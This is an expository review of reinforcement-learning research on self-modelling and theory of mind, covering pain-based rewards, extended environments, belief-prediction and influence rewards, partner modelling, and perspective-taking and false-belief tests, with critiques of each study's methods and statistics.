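In *Exploration Through Introspection*, Petrowski and Gašić (2026) reward an agent partly according to an estimate of its own pain. Their starting hypothesis, taken from the psychologist Francesca Happé, is that people use a single system to think about their own and other people's mental states. If so, an agent that models its own states would have part of what it needs to model those of others.

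The agent's reward, which Petrowski and Gašić call its well-being, is

w₁ · Objective + w₂ · Expect + w₃ · Compare − w₄ · Pain

Objective is 1 when the agent is on the food square and 0 elsewhere. Expect measures the outcome against what the agent had expected, and Compare measures it against a fixed aspiration level. The weights w₁ to w₄ set how much each term counts. Petrowski and Gašić take every term except pain from earlier work on reinforcement learning and happiness, and they call the sum of those terms the agent's happiness.

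Pain is a probability that comes from a hidden Markov model, a standard tool for estimating a state that one cannot observe directly from signs that one can. The hidden state is "pain" or "no pain". The sign is "noxious" if the agent's happiness has just come out below zero and "harmless" otherwise. Petrowski and Gašić use two versions, with numbers adapted from a model of pain perception in people:

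| Probability of | Normal pain | Chronic pain |
|---|---|---|
| pain, if there was pain one step earlier | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| pain, if there was none one step earlier | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| a noxious sign during pain | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| a noxious sign without pain | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Suppose the normal version currently puts the probability of pain at 0.05. Before seeing the next sign, it expects pain with probability 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.205. If the sign is noxious, Bayes' rule raises this to

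0.8 × 0.205 / (0.8 × 0.205 + 0.1 × 0.795) = 0.67

and if the sign is harmless, the same calculation with 0.2 and 0.9 lowers it to 0.05. The history before the latest sign hardly matters. Because the expected probability always lies between 0.2 and 0.3, the belief ends up between 0.67 and 0.77 after any noxious sign and between 0.05 and 0.09 after any harmless one. Petrowski and Gašić say that the normal version smooths the happiness signal into a stable belief, but with these numbers it mostly reports whether the latest happiness was negative.

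In the chronic version, a noxious sign is equally likely with and without pain, so the signs carry no information about pain. The agent's belief starts at about 0.78 and stays there for its whole life.

The agent is alone on a seven-by-seven grid with one food square. It learns by Q-learning, keeping a value for every action in every square and usually taking the action with the highest value. In one world, the food stays in place for the agent's lifetime of 2,500 steps. In the other, the lifetime is 5,000 steps and the food moves to a different corner every 1,250 steps. Petrowski and Gašić tried 312,130 reward functions in each world. For each combination of happiness terms, they report the best agent without pain, the best with normal pain and the best with chronic pain. Each score below is the number of steps the agent spent on the food, averaged over 300 runs.

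| Happiness terms | Fixed food: no pain | normal | chronic | Moving food: no pain | normal | chronic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 1,859 | 2,280 | 2,266 | 1,587 | 3,102 | 4,143 |
| Expect | 1,973 | 2,296 | 2,295 | 2,371 | 3,896 | 4,198 |
| Compare | 2,272 | 2,269 | 2,270 | 4,171 | 4,173 | 4,178 |
| Objective + Expect | 1,973 | 2,296 | 2,295 | 2,371 | 3,814 | 4,215 |
| Objective + Compare | 2,272 | 2,269 | 2,270 | 4,009 | 4,166 | 4,205 |
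| Expect + Compare | 2,291 | 2,311 | 2,300 | 4,194 | 4,223 | 4,235 |
| All three | 2,291 | 2,311 | 2,301 | 4,195 | 4,210 | 4,236 |

Agents with a pain term do significantly better in most rows of the results table, and some of the gains are very large. Petrowski and Gašić conclude that an agent performs better when it models one of its own aversive states.

The chronic agents are a problem for this conclusion because they beat the normal agents in every row of the moving-food world. Their belief never changes, so they model nothing about themselves and lose a fixed amount of reward at every step. The normal agents in the "Objective" row don't learn anything about themselves either. Their happiness is never negative, every sign is harmless, and the belief settles at about 0.05 within a few steps. They still gain 421 steps with fixed food and 1,515 with moving food.

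A fixed penalty helps because of the way Q-learning works. Subtracting a constant c from every reward has exactly the same effect on the agent's choices as leaving the rewards alone and starting every value higher by

c / (1 − γ)

where γ, the discount factor, is 0.99 here, so the increase is 100c. An agent that starts with high values finds that everything it tries falls short of them, so it keeps turning to actions it hasn't tried and soon covers the grid. Researchers know this trick as optimistic initialisation. For the best chronic agent in the "Objective" row with moving food, w₁ is 0.7 and w₄ is 0.9, so the penalty is 0.9 × 0.78 = 0.7 per step. If the values start at zero, as is usual, this is equivalent to starting them at 70, which is exactly what the agent would earn by sitting on the food for ever. The agent without pain has no such incentive and depends on random moves to find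 the food. The best one made a random move 10% of the time, which also kept knocking it off the food, whereas the best agents with pain needed only 1%.

The "Compare" row comes close to testing this explanation directly, because a fixed aspiration level already acts as a fixed penalty. In that row, adding pain made no significant difference in either world. In the "Objective + Compare" row, pain did help with moving food, but this is also consistent with the explanation. Within the range of weights that Petrowski and Gašić tried, the aspiration level could cancel at most 91% of the reward for being on the food. With the chronic pain term added, the best agent's penalty cancelled almost all of it.

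The same arithmetic explains behaviour that Petrowski and Gašić compare to addiction. Their best chronic agent in the "Objective + Expect" row has negative well-being everywhere except on the food, where it rises to about zero. They interpret this as relief-seeking. In the simpler "Objective" row, the food reward and the penalty are both 0.7, so well-being on the food is zero by construction. Petrowski and Gašić note that the chronic version approximates a constant deduction and that neither version represents clinical pain.

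The strongest evidence that the inference itself helps comes from the fixed-food world with both Expect and Compare. The normal agent, whose belief does change there, spends about 2,311 steps on the food, compared with 2,300 for the chronic agent and 2,291 for the agent without pain. Its advantage over the chronic agent, about ten steps in 2,500, is small, and some of it could be due to chance because the settings were chosen as the best of many thousands.

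The agent also has no injury to infer. In a patient, an injury might be the hidden state behind a sensation, and an estimate of it can be right or wrong. In the grid, "pain" refers only to the happiness score from which the program calculates it. A better test of introspection would give the agent a real hidden condition, such as damage that makes some of its moves fail, and compare an agent that infers it with one that receives a fixed penalty of the same average size. Petrowski and Gašić leave the extension to other agents' states for future work. Their paper appears in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*, whose editors, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), describe a "ravine" between scientific and engineering understanding of theory of mind.

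### Environments that simulate the agent

In an ordinary environment, an agent's reward depends on what it has done. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) proposes "extended environments", in which the reward can also depend on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. The environment determines this by running a copy of the agent. Formally, an extended environment is a function of the agent itself as well as the history of observations, rewards and actions that an ordinary environment uses.

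In one of their examples, the agent goes from room to room, and a quarter of the rooms contain a button. In a room with a button, pushing it earns +1 and leaving it alone costs 1. In a room without one, the agent's action makes no difference. Instead, the environment shows a copy of the agent the same history but with a button in the current room. If the copy pushes the button, the real agent loses 1, and if it doesn't, the real agent gains 1. The average reward per room for an agent that always pushes is

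0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.5

and for an agent that never pushes it is +0.5. The agent does best by turning down a reward every time one is on offer.

Standard algorithms fail at this. After 100,000 steps, Q-learning averaged a reward of −0.45 per step, DQN −0.47, A2C −0.50 and PPO −0.24. They correctly learn that pushing is rewarded in rooms with a button, but they treat the rewards in the other rooms as random.

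Alexander and colleagues argue from such cases that an agent needs self-reflection to do well on average across many extended environments. To do well, an agent usually has to pay attention to whatever its rewards depend on. Here the rewards depend on the agent's own hypothetical behaviour, so the agent has to consider what it would do. Alexander and colleagues compare this to a game whose rules depend on the contents of a box that the player may open without penalty. A sensible player would look in the box, which stands for the agent itself.

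The argument works better as a claim that self-modelling is efficient than as a claim that it is necessary. A program could push every button for 1,000 rooms, push none for the next 1,000, and keep whichever policy earned more. It would get average rewards of about −0.5 and +0.5 and stop pushing, without predicting what it would do in a different room. This works because there are only two policies to compare. In an environment with millions of possible policies, trying them all would take far too long, and an agent that could predict its own actions might find the pattern after a few rooms.

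Another of their environments is a repeated version of Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle in which a player may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a visible $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave the $1,000. In this environment, a copy of the agent serves as the predictor. Standard algorithms quickly learned without help to take only the closed box, although they had no information about how the game worked.

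Alexander and colleagues assembled 25 extended environments into a test and also ran each agent on reversed versions, with every reward multiplied by −1, so that an agent that ignores its surroundings scores zero. They also tested a modification called the "reality check". A modified agent looks through its history and checks that every action in it is one it would have taken. If it finds one that isn't, the history cannot be real, so the agent must be a simulated copy, and from then on it just repeats its first action. The scores were:

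| Agent | Original | With reality check |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 0.757 | 0.715 |
| A2C | 0.615 | 0.637 |
| Q-learning | 0.540 | 0.572 |
| DQN | 0.517 | 0.607 |
| PPO | 0.070 | 0.333 |

The simple rule is to take the first action that has never led to a punishment after the current observation. It involves no reflection, yet it scores higher than every learning algorithm tested. Alexander and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of their environments, which they chose for theoretical interest. For now, a high score on the test is not evidence of self-reflection.

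The reality check improved all four learning algorithms. Alexander and colleagues prove that it never changes what an agent does in a real history, only what its copies do in impossible ones. They attribute the improvement to the copies' simpler behaviour, which makes the environment easier to predict. Checking one's own past actions is arguably a form of self-reflection, but the programmers wrote this check rather than the agent learning it. The proof also implies that no test in an ordinary environment, however long, could distinguish a modified agent from an unmodified one. In a later version of the paper, Alexander and colleagues say only that average performance "could be considered" a measure of self-reflection. They also replace their earlier claim that the reality check seems to increase self-reflection with the weaker claim that it seems to improve some agents' performance.

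In one of the environments, the agent plays a parent who decides at each step whether to feed a baby, and earns +1 if the baby laughs and −1 if it cries. The baby is a copy of the agent, but is rewarded for being neither hungry nor overfed. A parent that could work out what it would do in the baby's place could predict the baby well. Alexander and colleagues suggest that self-reflection may have evolved this way, since animals mostly deal with relatives whose behaviour resembles their own. This is the same idea as simulation theory. However, they don't test whether any of their agents predicts the baby in this way.

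### An agent with an explicit entry for itself

All these designs leave the agent to discover, or at least estimate, facts about itself. In *Towards Conscious RL Agents By Construction*, Nachkov (2024) instead builds the self into the program. His Pong-playing agent, SubjectZero, extends MuZero, which learns a model of a game and plans by simulating moves in it.

SubjectZero stores a separate list of numbers for its own paddle, the opponent's paddle and the ball. At each step, one network estimates where these objects are in the picture, and another predicts a signal that represents the state of the agent's body. This signal is −1 if the ball has passed the agent's paddle, +1 if it has passed the opponent's, and 0 otherwise. The program adds each object's position to its list, but adds the body signal's features only to the list for the agent's paddle. It then combines the lists with the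 matching parts of the picture and uses the result to plan. The network that finds objects also works on simulated futures, so SubjectZero can track where its paddle would be if it moved up or stayed still.

Nachkov uses this design to illustrate his criterion for consciousness, which is that an agent continuously associates what it senses with an explicit representation of itself. Having such a representation counts as self-awareness, which he considers necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. He says SubjectZero has no humanlike experiences but can support a primitive story in which it exists and feels. The criterion is easy to satisfy. A car's navigation system continuously attaches satellite readings to an arrow that stands for the car, and few people would call it conscious.

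SubjectZero mainly shows that a reinforcement-learning agent with a self-model can be built. Nachkov reports that it learns to play Pong "effortlessly" and locates the objects accurately, but gives no scores. He suggests that removing the body signal or the object locations would imitate altered states of consciousness, but doesn't report trying either. He therefore has no measure of what the entry for the self contributes, and MuZero already plays Atari games without one.

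Unlike MARTI-5, SubjectZero does not have to learn which paddle is its own. Nachkov trained the locating network on the true positions from the game's memory, always in the same order, so one entry represented the agent's paddle from the start. SubjectZero distinguishes self from other only by which entry receives the body signal. The opponent's entry describes what its paddle is and where it is, but cannot represent what the opponent can see or is trying to do.

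## Agents rewarded for predicting what others believe

In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues rewarded agents for accurately estimating what other agents believe, and tested whether this improved their play. Researchers usually train agents on a social task and hope that theory of mind develops, but Aru and colleagues had pointed out that an agent trained this way may succeed through a shortcut instead.

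### One's own belief plus a learned difference

In this design, each number in one layer of the policy network represents a "belief", meaning the agent's estimate of a fact that the designers chose. For example, one number might be the probability that a door is locked. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between this layer and the true state of the environment.

The list may leave out something the agent needs, so another part of the network, the residual, produces a compressed summary of the observation. The rest of the policy receives both the beliefs b and the residual z. If the residual also carried information about the door, the policy could use that and ignore the belief layer. To prevent this, training reduces the mutual information between the two:

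I(B; Z) = D_KL( P(B, Z) ‖ P(B) P(Z) )

This measures how statistically dependent the beliefs and the residual are, and it is zero only if neither gives any information about the other. The program minimises an estimated upper bound on this quantity, so the two may still share a little information.

The agent also estimates the beliefs of every other agent i:

Bᵢ = b + f(x)ᵢ

Here x is the agent's observation and f is a neural network. The agent starts from its own belief and adds a learned difference. Oguntola and colleagues call Bᵢ a second-order belief, although psychologists would call the corresponding test first-order. The reward is then

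r_tom = −(1/K) Σᵢ error(Bᵢ, b⁽ⁱ⁾)

r = r_task + λ · r_tom

where K is the number of agents, b⁽ⁱ⁾ is the content of agent i's own belief layer, and λ sets how much the estimates count compared with the task.

This design represents the self-other distinction with f, the difference between the belief an agent attributes to another and its own belief. Suppose you and I are looking for one of two landmarks, and I give the left one a probability of 0.9 while you give it 0.5. If f = 0, I attribute my own 0.9 to you, and the squared error is (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16. If f = −0.4, I attribute 0.5 to you and the error is 0. An agent whose f is always zero treats everyone as sharing its beliefs, the same mistake a child makes by saying that Sally will look in the box.

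The paper's example is a locked door that agent A believes is unlocked. Agent B should believe that the door is locked and that A thinks it is unlocked. The paper prints these two beliefs the wrong way round. If 1 stands for "locked", B's own belief is 1 and the correct difference is −1.

It is less clear how a reward could teach f this difference, because rewards reinforce actions and an estimate is not an action. Oguntola and colleagues write that they use the error as a reward instead of as a directly supervised training target, but they do not explain how f itself learns. The reward can change behaviour, as they intend. An agent gets more reward when it can tell what the others believe, so it may learn to watch or communicate with them.

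If rewards could also change the belief layer, two teammates could both settle on a belief of 0.5 about everything and predict each other perfectly. The program therefore updates the belief layer only by comparing it with the true state of the environment. The program needs access to the agents' belief layers during training to calculate the reward. This access is not needed after training, so a trained agent can play with strangers, including people.

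### A game of hiding the target

Oguntola and colleagues tested the reward in a game in which two "good" agents and one adversary move around a flat area with two landmarks. One landmark is the target, but none of the agents knows at the start which one. The good agents share a score that rises when one of them is near the target and when the adversary is far from it. They also observe a weighted sum of their distances to the target, so they can work out which landmark it is from how this sum changes as they move. The adversary loses more points the farther it is from the target. It can identify the target only by watching the other agents move, so a good agent that heads straight for the target reveals it.

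The episode ends when time runs out or when the adversary reaches a landmark. The adversary gets a bonus if the landmark is the target and a penalty if it isn't, and both are larger the earlier it arrives. (The printed formula has the two signs reversed, presumably by mistake.) The belief layer covers which landmark is the target and how much weight each agent's distance has in the sum.

The program trained one side while the other stayed fixed, and swapped their roles every 100,000 steps. The table gives the average score per episode over five training runs.

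| Set-up | Good agents | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No belief layer | 1.889 | −15.32 |
| Own beliefs only, on both sides | 2.209 | −15.17 |
| Own beliefs, plus the added reward for the good agents | 2.760 | −17.78 |
| Own beliefs, plus the added reward for the adversary | 1.636 | −14.01 |

In both cases, the side with the added reward did better and its opponent did worse. Oguntola and colleagues call the improvements significant but report only a variance for each average, with no statistical test. If these are variances between the five runs, the good agents scored 0.55 higher than when they had only their own beliefs, a gain of about 1.7 standard errors that could be due to chance. The adversary's gain of 1.16 is 3.4 standard errors. The clearest effect is the adversary's loss of 2.61 points when the good agents have the reward, about 7.5 standard errors.

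The agents also behaved differently with the added reward. Without it, each good agent drifted towards a different landmark and the adversary seemed to drift at random. Good agents with the reward sometimes swapped landmarks during an episode, which would make their positions harder to interpret. An adversary with the reward moved quickly to one landmark.

### Explanations that do not involve beliefs

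The adversary may have become more decisive simply because touching either landmark ends the episode and stops its losses from r_tom. Because r_tom is minus an error, it can never be positive, and every step with an imperfect estimate lowers the agent's reward. If the adversary rushed to a landmark at random, the bonus and the penalty would cancel out on average, but it would no longer lose points for its distance from the target. Its score could improve even if it had learned nothing more about the good agents. Petrowski and Gašić's "pain" term raised scores in a similar way, by acting as a fixed penalty. One could test this explanation by giving the adversary a constant penalty per step of the same average size as r_tom.

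The reward also depends on how confident the other agent is. When the belief is about which landmark is the target, the paper measures error by cross-entropy instead of squared error. If the other agent's belief enters the formula as a probability, even a perfect estimate incurs a penalty, which grows with the other agent's uncertainty. A perfect estimate of a 50% belief gets a reward of −0.69, while a perfect estimate of a 99% belief gets −0.06. The good agents therefore lose reward when the adversary is uncertain and hardly any when it is confident, even if it is wrong. This gives them an incentive to mislead the adversary that is unrelated to estimating its beliefs more accurately, and it could account for part of the adversary's large loss.

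Squared error has a related weakness. Two teammates who always stay together and see the same things will hold nearly the same beliefs, so an f of zero gives almost no error. The reward can therefore lead agents to avoid differences in belief instead of learning to represent them. Oguntola and colleagues report no figures for how accurate the estimates were, so readers cannot tell whether the agents learned to track beliefs that differed from their own.

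The experiment also lacks a control in which agents are rewarded for predicting something non-mental, such as where the others will be ten steps later. That reward would also encourage agents to watch each other closely. Without this comparison, it is unclear whether predicting beliefs in particular helped. The experiment also doesn't test agents that estimate beliefs without being rewarded for it, although some networks develop a model of their partner without any such reward. Oguntola and colleagues call their results preliminary because they come from a single, relatively simple game.

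During training, the target for each estimate is a number taken directly from another agent's network, whereas a child can learn about Sally only from what she does and says. The design therefore leaves open whether an agent could learn to attribute beliefs from behaviour alone.

### Rewarding influence on what others do

An earlier reward depended on other agents' actions and did not require anyone to label their beliefs. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded an agent for affecting what the others do. At each step, the program works out how another agent would probably act given what the first agent has just done, and how it would probably act if the first agent had done something else. For agent k, the reward for influence is

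cₖ = Σⱼ D_KL( p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) ‖ p(aⱼ | s) )

where aₖ is k's action, aⱼ is agent j's action, and s is the situation. The second distribution is an average over all the actions k could have taken. For example, suppose k moves or stands still equally often, and j goes north with probability 0.9 if k moves and 0.1 if it does not. On average j goes north half the time. If k moves, it earns 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. If j ignores k altogether, k earns nothing.

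Jaques and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two apple-collecting games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents clean a river, and an agent cannot collect apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so greedy picking depletes the supply for everyone. In the basic version of the method, the program reads the other agents' probable actions directly from their policies. The second version rewards agents for influencing others through messages. In the third, each agent has its own neural network model that predicts the others' next actions from what it observes. The table gives the group's total reward.

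| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm (A3C) | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method that penalises inequality | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic version | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, with a model of the others | 392 | 588 |

Every version did better than the standard algorithm, but none beat the earlier method in both games. That method had an advantage because its agents could see one another's rewards.

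Jaques and colleagues also ran a control that the study of belief prediction lacked, in which agents trained the same model of the others but received no reward based on it. These agents collected more task reward than the standard agents but less than those given the influence reward. Learning to predict others therefore helped on its own, presumably because the network picked up information that the policy could also use, and adding the influence reward helped further. However, because that reward was for influence rather than accurate prediction, the result provides little evidence about whether rewarding accuracy would help.

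One agent in Cleanup learned to move only when it was going after an apple and to stand still otherwise. A neighbour that could not see the apple could then infer from the movement that there was one. The reward measures only the change in the neighbour's action, and the agent's policy need not represent what the neighbour knows, even though an observer might say that the agent was telling its neighbour something or changing the neighbour's beliefs.

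In a smaller experiment, one agent is shut in a box, and another can either let it out or keep eating apples from an unlimited supply. After training, standard agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs. Letting the trapped agent out creates an opportunity to earn more of this reward, because an agent that can do very little offers little to influence. The behaviour therefore need not reflect kindness, though it is easy to describe that way. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can also be uncooperative. For example, an agent can influence another by blocking a doorway it wants to go through.

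### Using one's own policy to infer another's goal

*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent called Self Other-Modeling (SOM), which infers another player's goal by working out which goal would have led it to act as that player did. This approach implements simulation theory and adds no reward for prediction.

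SOM's policy network takes as input the positions on the board, the agent's own goal, and its guess at the other player's goal. The agent uses this network to choose its own moves. To interpret the other player's move, it runs the same network with the roles swapped, putting the other player's position and guessed goal in place of its own. It then adjusts the guess, usually in ten small steps, to make the observed move more probable. Suppose the possible goals are orange, cyan and red, and the other player has just stepped left. If the agent would step left 60% of the time when collecting orange coins and 20% of the time when collecting either of the other colours, its guess shifts towards orange.

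In the coin game, two players on a grid of 64 squares each have a secret colour. There are four coins of each of three colours, and both players receive

(coins of the first player's colour)² + (coins of the second player's colour)² − (coins of the third colour)²

They get 16 + 16 = 32 points for collecting only the eight useful coins, but 16 for collecting all twelve. Each player can see its own colour but has to work out the other's from the coins the other goes for.

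SOM picked up clearly more coins of its partner's colour than of the useless colour. Two rival agents instead used a network trained to predict the partner's next action. Their predictions were correct about half the time, but they picked up as many useless coins as coins of the partner's colour. In this game, predicting the partner's next action was not enough for an agent to use the partner's goal. SOM still collected more coins of its own colour than of its partner's, whereas an agent given the partner's true colour as input collected equal numbers of both.

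SOM also did well in a competitive game in which two players need some of the same scarce items. It won about 75–80% of games against the designs without an explicit goal estimate, which won 15–20%, but it lost by a large margin to an agent that knew its opponent's true goal. Its advantage was smaller in a third game, in which one player stands on a switch to hold a door open while the other walks through to its goal. The player at the switch has to know which door the other one wants, and it can infer this by simulation only if it has learned to play both roles, because otherwise its policy cannot predict how a player heading for a door would behave. Across the three games, SOM's final estimate of the other player's goal was correct in roughly 60–80% of episodes.

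SOM distinguishes self from other by swapping the inputs, while the belief-predicting agents use the learned difference f. Swapping needs no extra parameters but, like any simulation, works only for partners similar to the agent itself. Raileanu and colleagues leave other partners for future work. The difference f could in principle correct for any gap between two agents, if it is trained to take the right values. False beliefs also never arise in SOM, because both players see the whole board and only their goals are hidden.

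### Later models of a partner

In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) object that SOM chooses from a fixed list of possible goals, which many environments don't have. They also argue that no single definition of "intent" suits every task. In rock-paper-scissors only the opponent's next move matters, while a chess player also needs to foresee positions many moves ahead. Their agent trains four networks, which predict the opponents' next actions, what the opponents currently observe, the future state of the game, and the agent's own future reward. A fifth network learns how much weight to give each of the four, guided by how well the agent plays.

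The fourth prediction is about how the opponents' behaviour will affect the agent, whatever they believe or want. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues report that in some environments it was more informative than predictions of the opponents' actions or of future states. They did not include beliefs among the four, so this is not a direct comparison with belief prediction. But it shows that predicting a non-mental target can be at least as useful as predicting what researchers usually call intentions. Higher scores from a network that models "intent" are therefore weak evidence that the network represents an intention.

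Researchers have also used inferred intentions to help an agent work with partners it hasn't trained with. Agents that train together tend to develop private conventions, which fail with a new partner. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a guessing game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, and Bob has to guess the number. One trained pair might use signal A for 1 and B for 2, while another uses A for 1 and C for 2. If each number has its own signal, there are 24 possible codes, so Bob has to work out a new Alice's code as they play.

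Ni and colleagues run their main tests in a version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve onion soup. They first train ten partners in different styles and group them by how well they work together. They measure the similarity of two pairs by dividing the score they get after swapping partners by the score they get with their usual ones, so pairs that normally earn 200 points each but earn 100 each after the swap have a similarity of 0.5. For each group, they train a specialist cook that works well with it and a predictor of intentions. They also train a general predictor on all the partners together. When the agent plays with a stranger, it finds the group whose predictor gives the predictions closest to the general one's and hands control to that group's specialist.

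In six of seven kitchens, this agent did as well as or better than a single cook trained with all ten partners when the cooks could see everything. When they could not, it did so in all seven. In the hardest kitchen, its advantage grew with the number of training partners.

The "intention" in this system is the next thing the partner does with an object, such as picking up an onion. The labels come from recordings of what the partner did next, which assumes that a partner never changes its intention or presses the wrong button. When Ni and colleagues replaced their 44 intentions with the game's six basic controls, average scores fell only slightly. The system therefore needs to recognise a style of play, which it can do nearly as well from movements and button presses as from goals. It does not estimate what the partner believes, even in the kitchens where the two cooks see different things.

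Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, do include such an estimate. Their agent uses active inference, a framework in which an agent chooses actions that should lead to observations it prefers and reduce its uncertainty. This is not reinforcement learning, because the agent plans ahead and does not learn from rewards. It keeps one set of beliefs about itself and the world and another for what the other agent believes. At each step of its plan, it uses the other agent's estimated beliefs to work out what that agent would do, updates its own expectations, and chooses its action.

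Pitliya and colleagues tried this on a grid of nine squares. In one task, two agents in opposite corners had to swap places, and both got stuck for good if they tried to enter the same square. Two ordinary planners both headed for the centre and got stuck. When one agent had the model of the other, it expected the other to take the centre and went around. In the second task, both agents knew of an apple in one corner and were unsure about the rest of the grid. The ordinary planners both went for that apple, and only one got it. The agent with the model looked elsewhere and found another apple, so both agents got one.

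These runs are illustrations without statistics, and the designers gave the agent the other's goals. Neither task required the two sets of beliefs to differ. On the first grid, both agents could see where everyone was. On the second, they started with the same knowledge about the apples, so an agent that attributed its own beliefs to the other would have made the same opening move. Keeping a separate set of beliefs for the other would have mattered if the known apple had disappeared and only one agent had found out, because that agent would have had to expect the other to keep walking towards an empty corner.

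## Perspective-taking and false-belief tests

Psychologists often test children and animals in situations where two individuals know different things, for example by hiding food from one animal while another watches. Computer scientists have rebuilt some of these tests as grid worlds, where they control exactly what each agent can see.

### Food that a rival cannot see

When two chimpanzees can reach the same food, the dominant one almost always gets it. In 2000, Brian Hare and colleagues put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee in cages facing each other, with food between them. In one condition, an obstacle hid a piece of food from the dominant but not from the subordinate. Subordinates got more food in this condition, so they apparently took into account what the dominant could see.

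*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) turned this experiment into a task for a reinforcement-learning agent, which plays the subordinate. The agent starts in the leftmost column of a grid, facing right. The dominant and one piece of food appear on random squares within a five-by-five area. The agent and the dominant can both see a long way, but only within the 180 degrees in front of them. The agent gets +1000 for eating food that the dominant cannot see and −1000 for eating food that the dominant can see. It also loses 0.1 points per time step. An episode ends when the agent eats or after 100 steps, so the agent can lose at most 10 points for taking too long.

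To earn the reward, the agent has to combine the dominant's position, the dominant's orientation and the food's position. Because the grid contains no obstacles, a short formula is enough. If d is the dominant's position, f is the food's position and u is an arrow one square long in the direction the dominant faces, the dominant sees the food when

(f − d) · u ≥ 0

Suppose the dominant stands in column 8 and faces left. It sees food in column 6 but not in column 10, whatever the row. The agent only has to check whether the food is on the side the dominant faces. (Squares directly beside the dominant count as visible.)

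In this task, the dominant stands still, learns nothing and never competes for the food. The program determines whether the food is in the dominant's line of sight and sets the reward accordingly. The agent would have to learn the same thing if the dominant were replaced with a lamp that lit half the area and food were poisonous in the light.

Labash and colleagues mainly wanted to know which kind of input makes the task easier. The input picture can be self-centred, turning with the agent, or map-like, with fixed coordinates. The agent's movements can also be self-centred ("forward", "left") or map-like ("north", "west"), which gives four combinations.

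The first test involved no movement. A network learned from labelled examples to judge from the opening picture whether the dominant agent could see the food. On arrangements held back from training, the network with map-like input passed 90% accuracy after four rounds of training and was nearly perfect after 20. With self-centred input, it reached only about 83% after 20 rounds.

The order changed when agents had to learn by trial and error and walk to the food. Labash and colleagues trained each agent for 20 million steps, then tested it from every possible starting arrangement. The agent with self-centred vision and movement acted correctly in 93.4% of the cases where it should have eaten the food and 99.3% of those where it should have avoided it. With map-like vision and movement, the figures were 78.5% and 95.9%. The agent with self-centred vision and map-like movement ate the food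 in only 32.6% of the cases where it should have. It had no information about which way it was facing, so seeing food straight ahead did not determine whether it should go north or west.

A low score in this task can reflect poor navigation instead of poor perspective taking. The input that made it easiest to judge what the dominant agent saw did not produce the best behaviour. The avoidance figures can also be misleading, because an agent that wandered for 100 steps without finding the food would count as having avoided it. The share of safe food that an agent ate is a better measure.

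The test also involved no new situations. Training lasted twenty million steps, or at least 200,000 episodes, so each of the 26,400 possible starting arrangements with self-centred vision came up at least seven times on average. The chimpanzees, by contrast, had no training on their task. Psychologists distinguish level 1 perspective taking, which is knowing whether someone else is aware of an object, from level 2, which is knowing how the object looks to them. Labash and colleagues place their agents at level 0, their term for level 1 behaviour after extensive training.

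Labash and colleagues also write that the agents probably used simpler cues and did not reconstruct the dominant's view. To earn the reward, the agents needed to know only one thing about that view, which was whether the food was in it. *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* (2018), which discusses an earlier stage of this work, likewise says only that the agent behaved "as if" it took the dominant's view into account. Labash and colleagues answer the objection that the agents had learned a change of coordinates and not perspective taking by saying that such changes also support basic perspective taking in mammalian brains. That is plausible, but it makes the change of coordinates only a component of perspective taking, and a camera system that aligns two viewpoints has that component too.

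### Predicting a false belief from outside

The dominant agent in this grid can be unaware of the food, but it can't have a false belief about it. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built a test in which an agent can have false beliefs. Their main system, ToMnet, is a network that predicts other agents' actions from observing their behaviour.

ToMnet has three parts. The first compresses recordings of an agent's past episodes into a list of numbers describing that agent's character, such as which object it prefers. The second does the same for the current episode so far, to estimate the agent's present mental state. The third uses both lists and the current state of the grid to predict the agent's next action, which object it will take, and which squares it will visit. ToMnet is trained by supervised learning, which compares each prediction with what the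 agent did and corrects the network.

The agents it watches are reinforcement-learning agents in a maze with a star and four coloured objects. An agent earns the most by going to the star first and then to its favourite object. In the main version of the test, the agent sees only a five-by-five window around itself, but it has a memory, so it can return to an object it passed earlier. Whenever an agent reaches the star, there is a 10% chance that the four objects instantly change places. If the swap happens outside its window, the agent doesn't notice and heads for its favourite object's old location.

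Rabinowitz and colleagues used these swaps to build a Sally-Anne test. They made an agent that prefers blue walk past the blue object and on to the star, and then either swapped the objects or left them alone. The agent corresponds to Sally, the swap to Anne, and ToMnet to the child, who sees everything. The researchers measured how much the swap reduced the agent's probability of turning back towards the place where it had seen the blue object:

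(p without swap − p with swap) / p without swap

For example, a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 is a reduction of 75%. When the blue object had been within two squares of the star, the agent could see that it was gone and became much less likely to turn back. When the object had been farther away, the swap did not affect the agent's next move.

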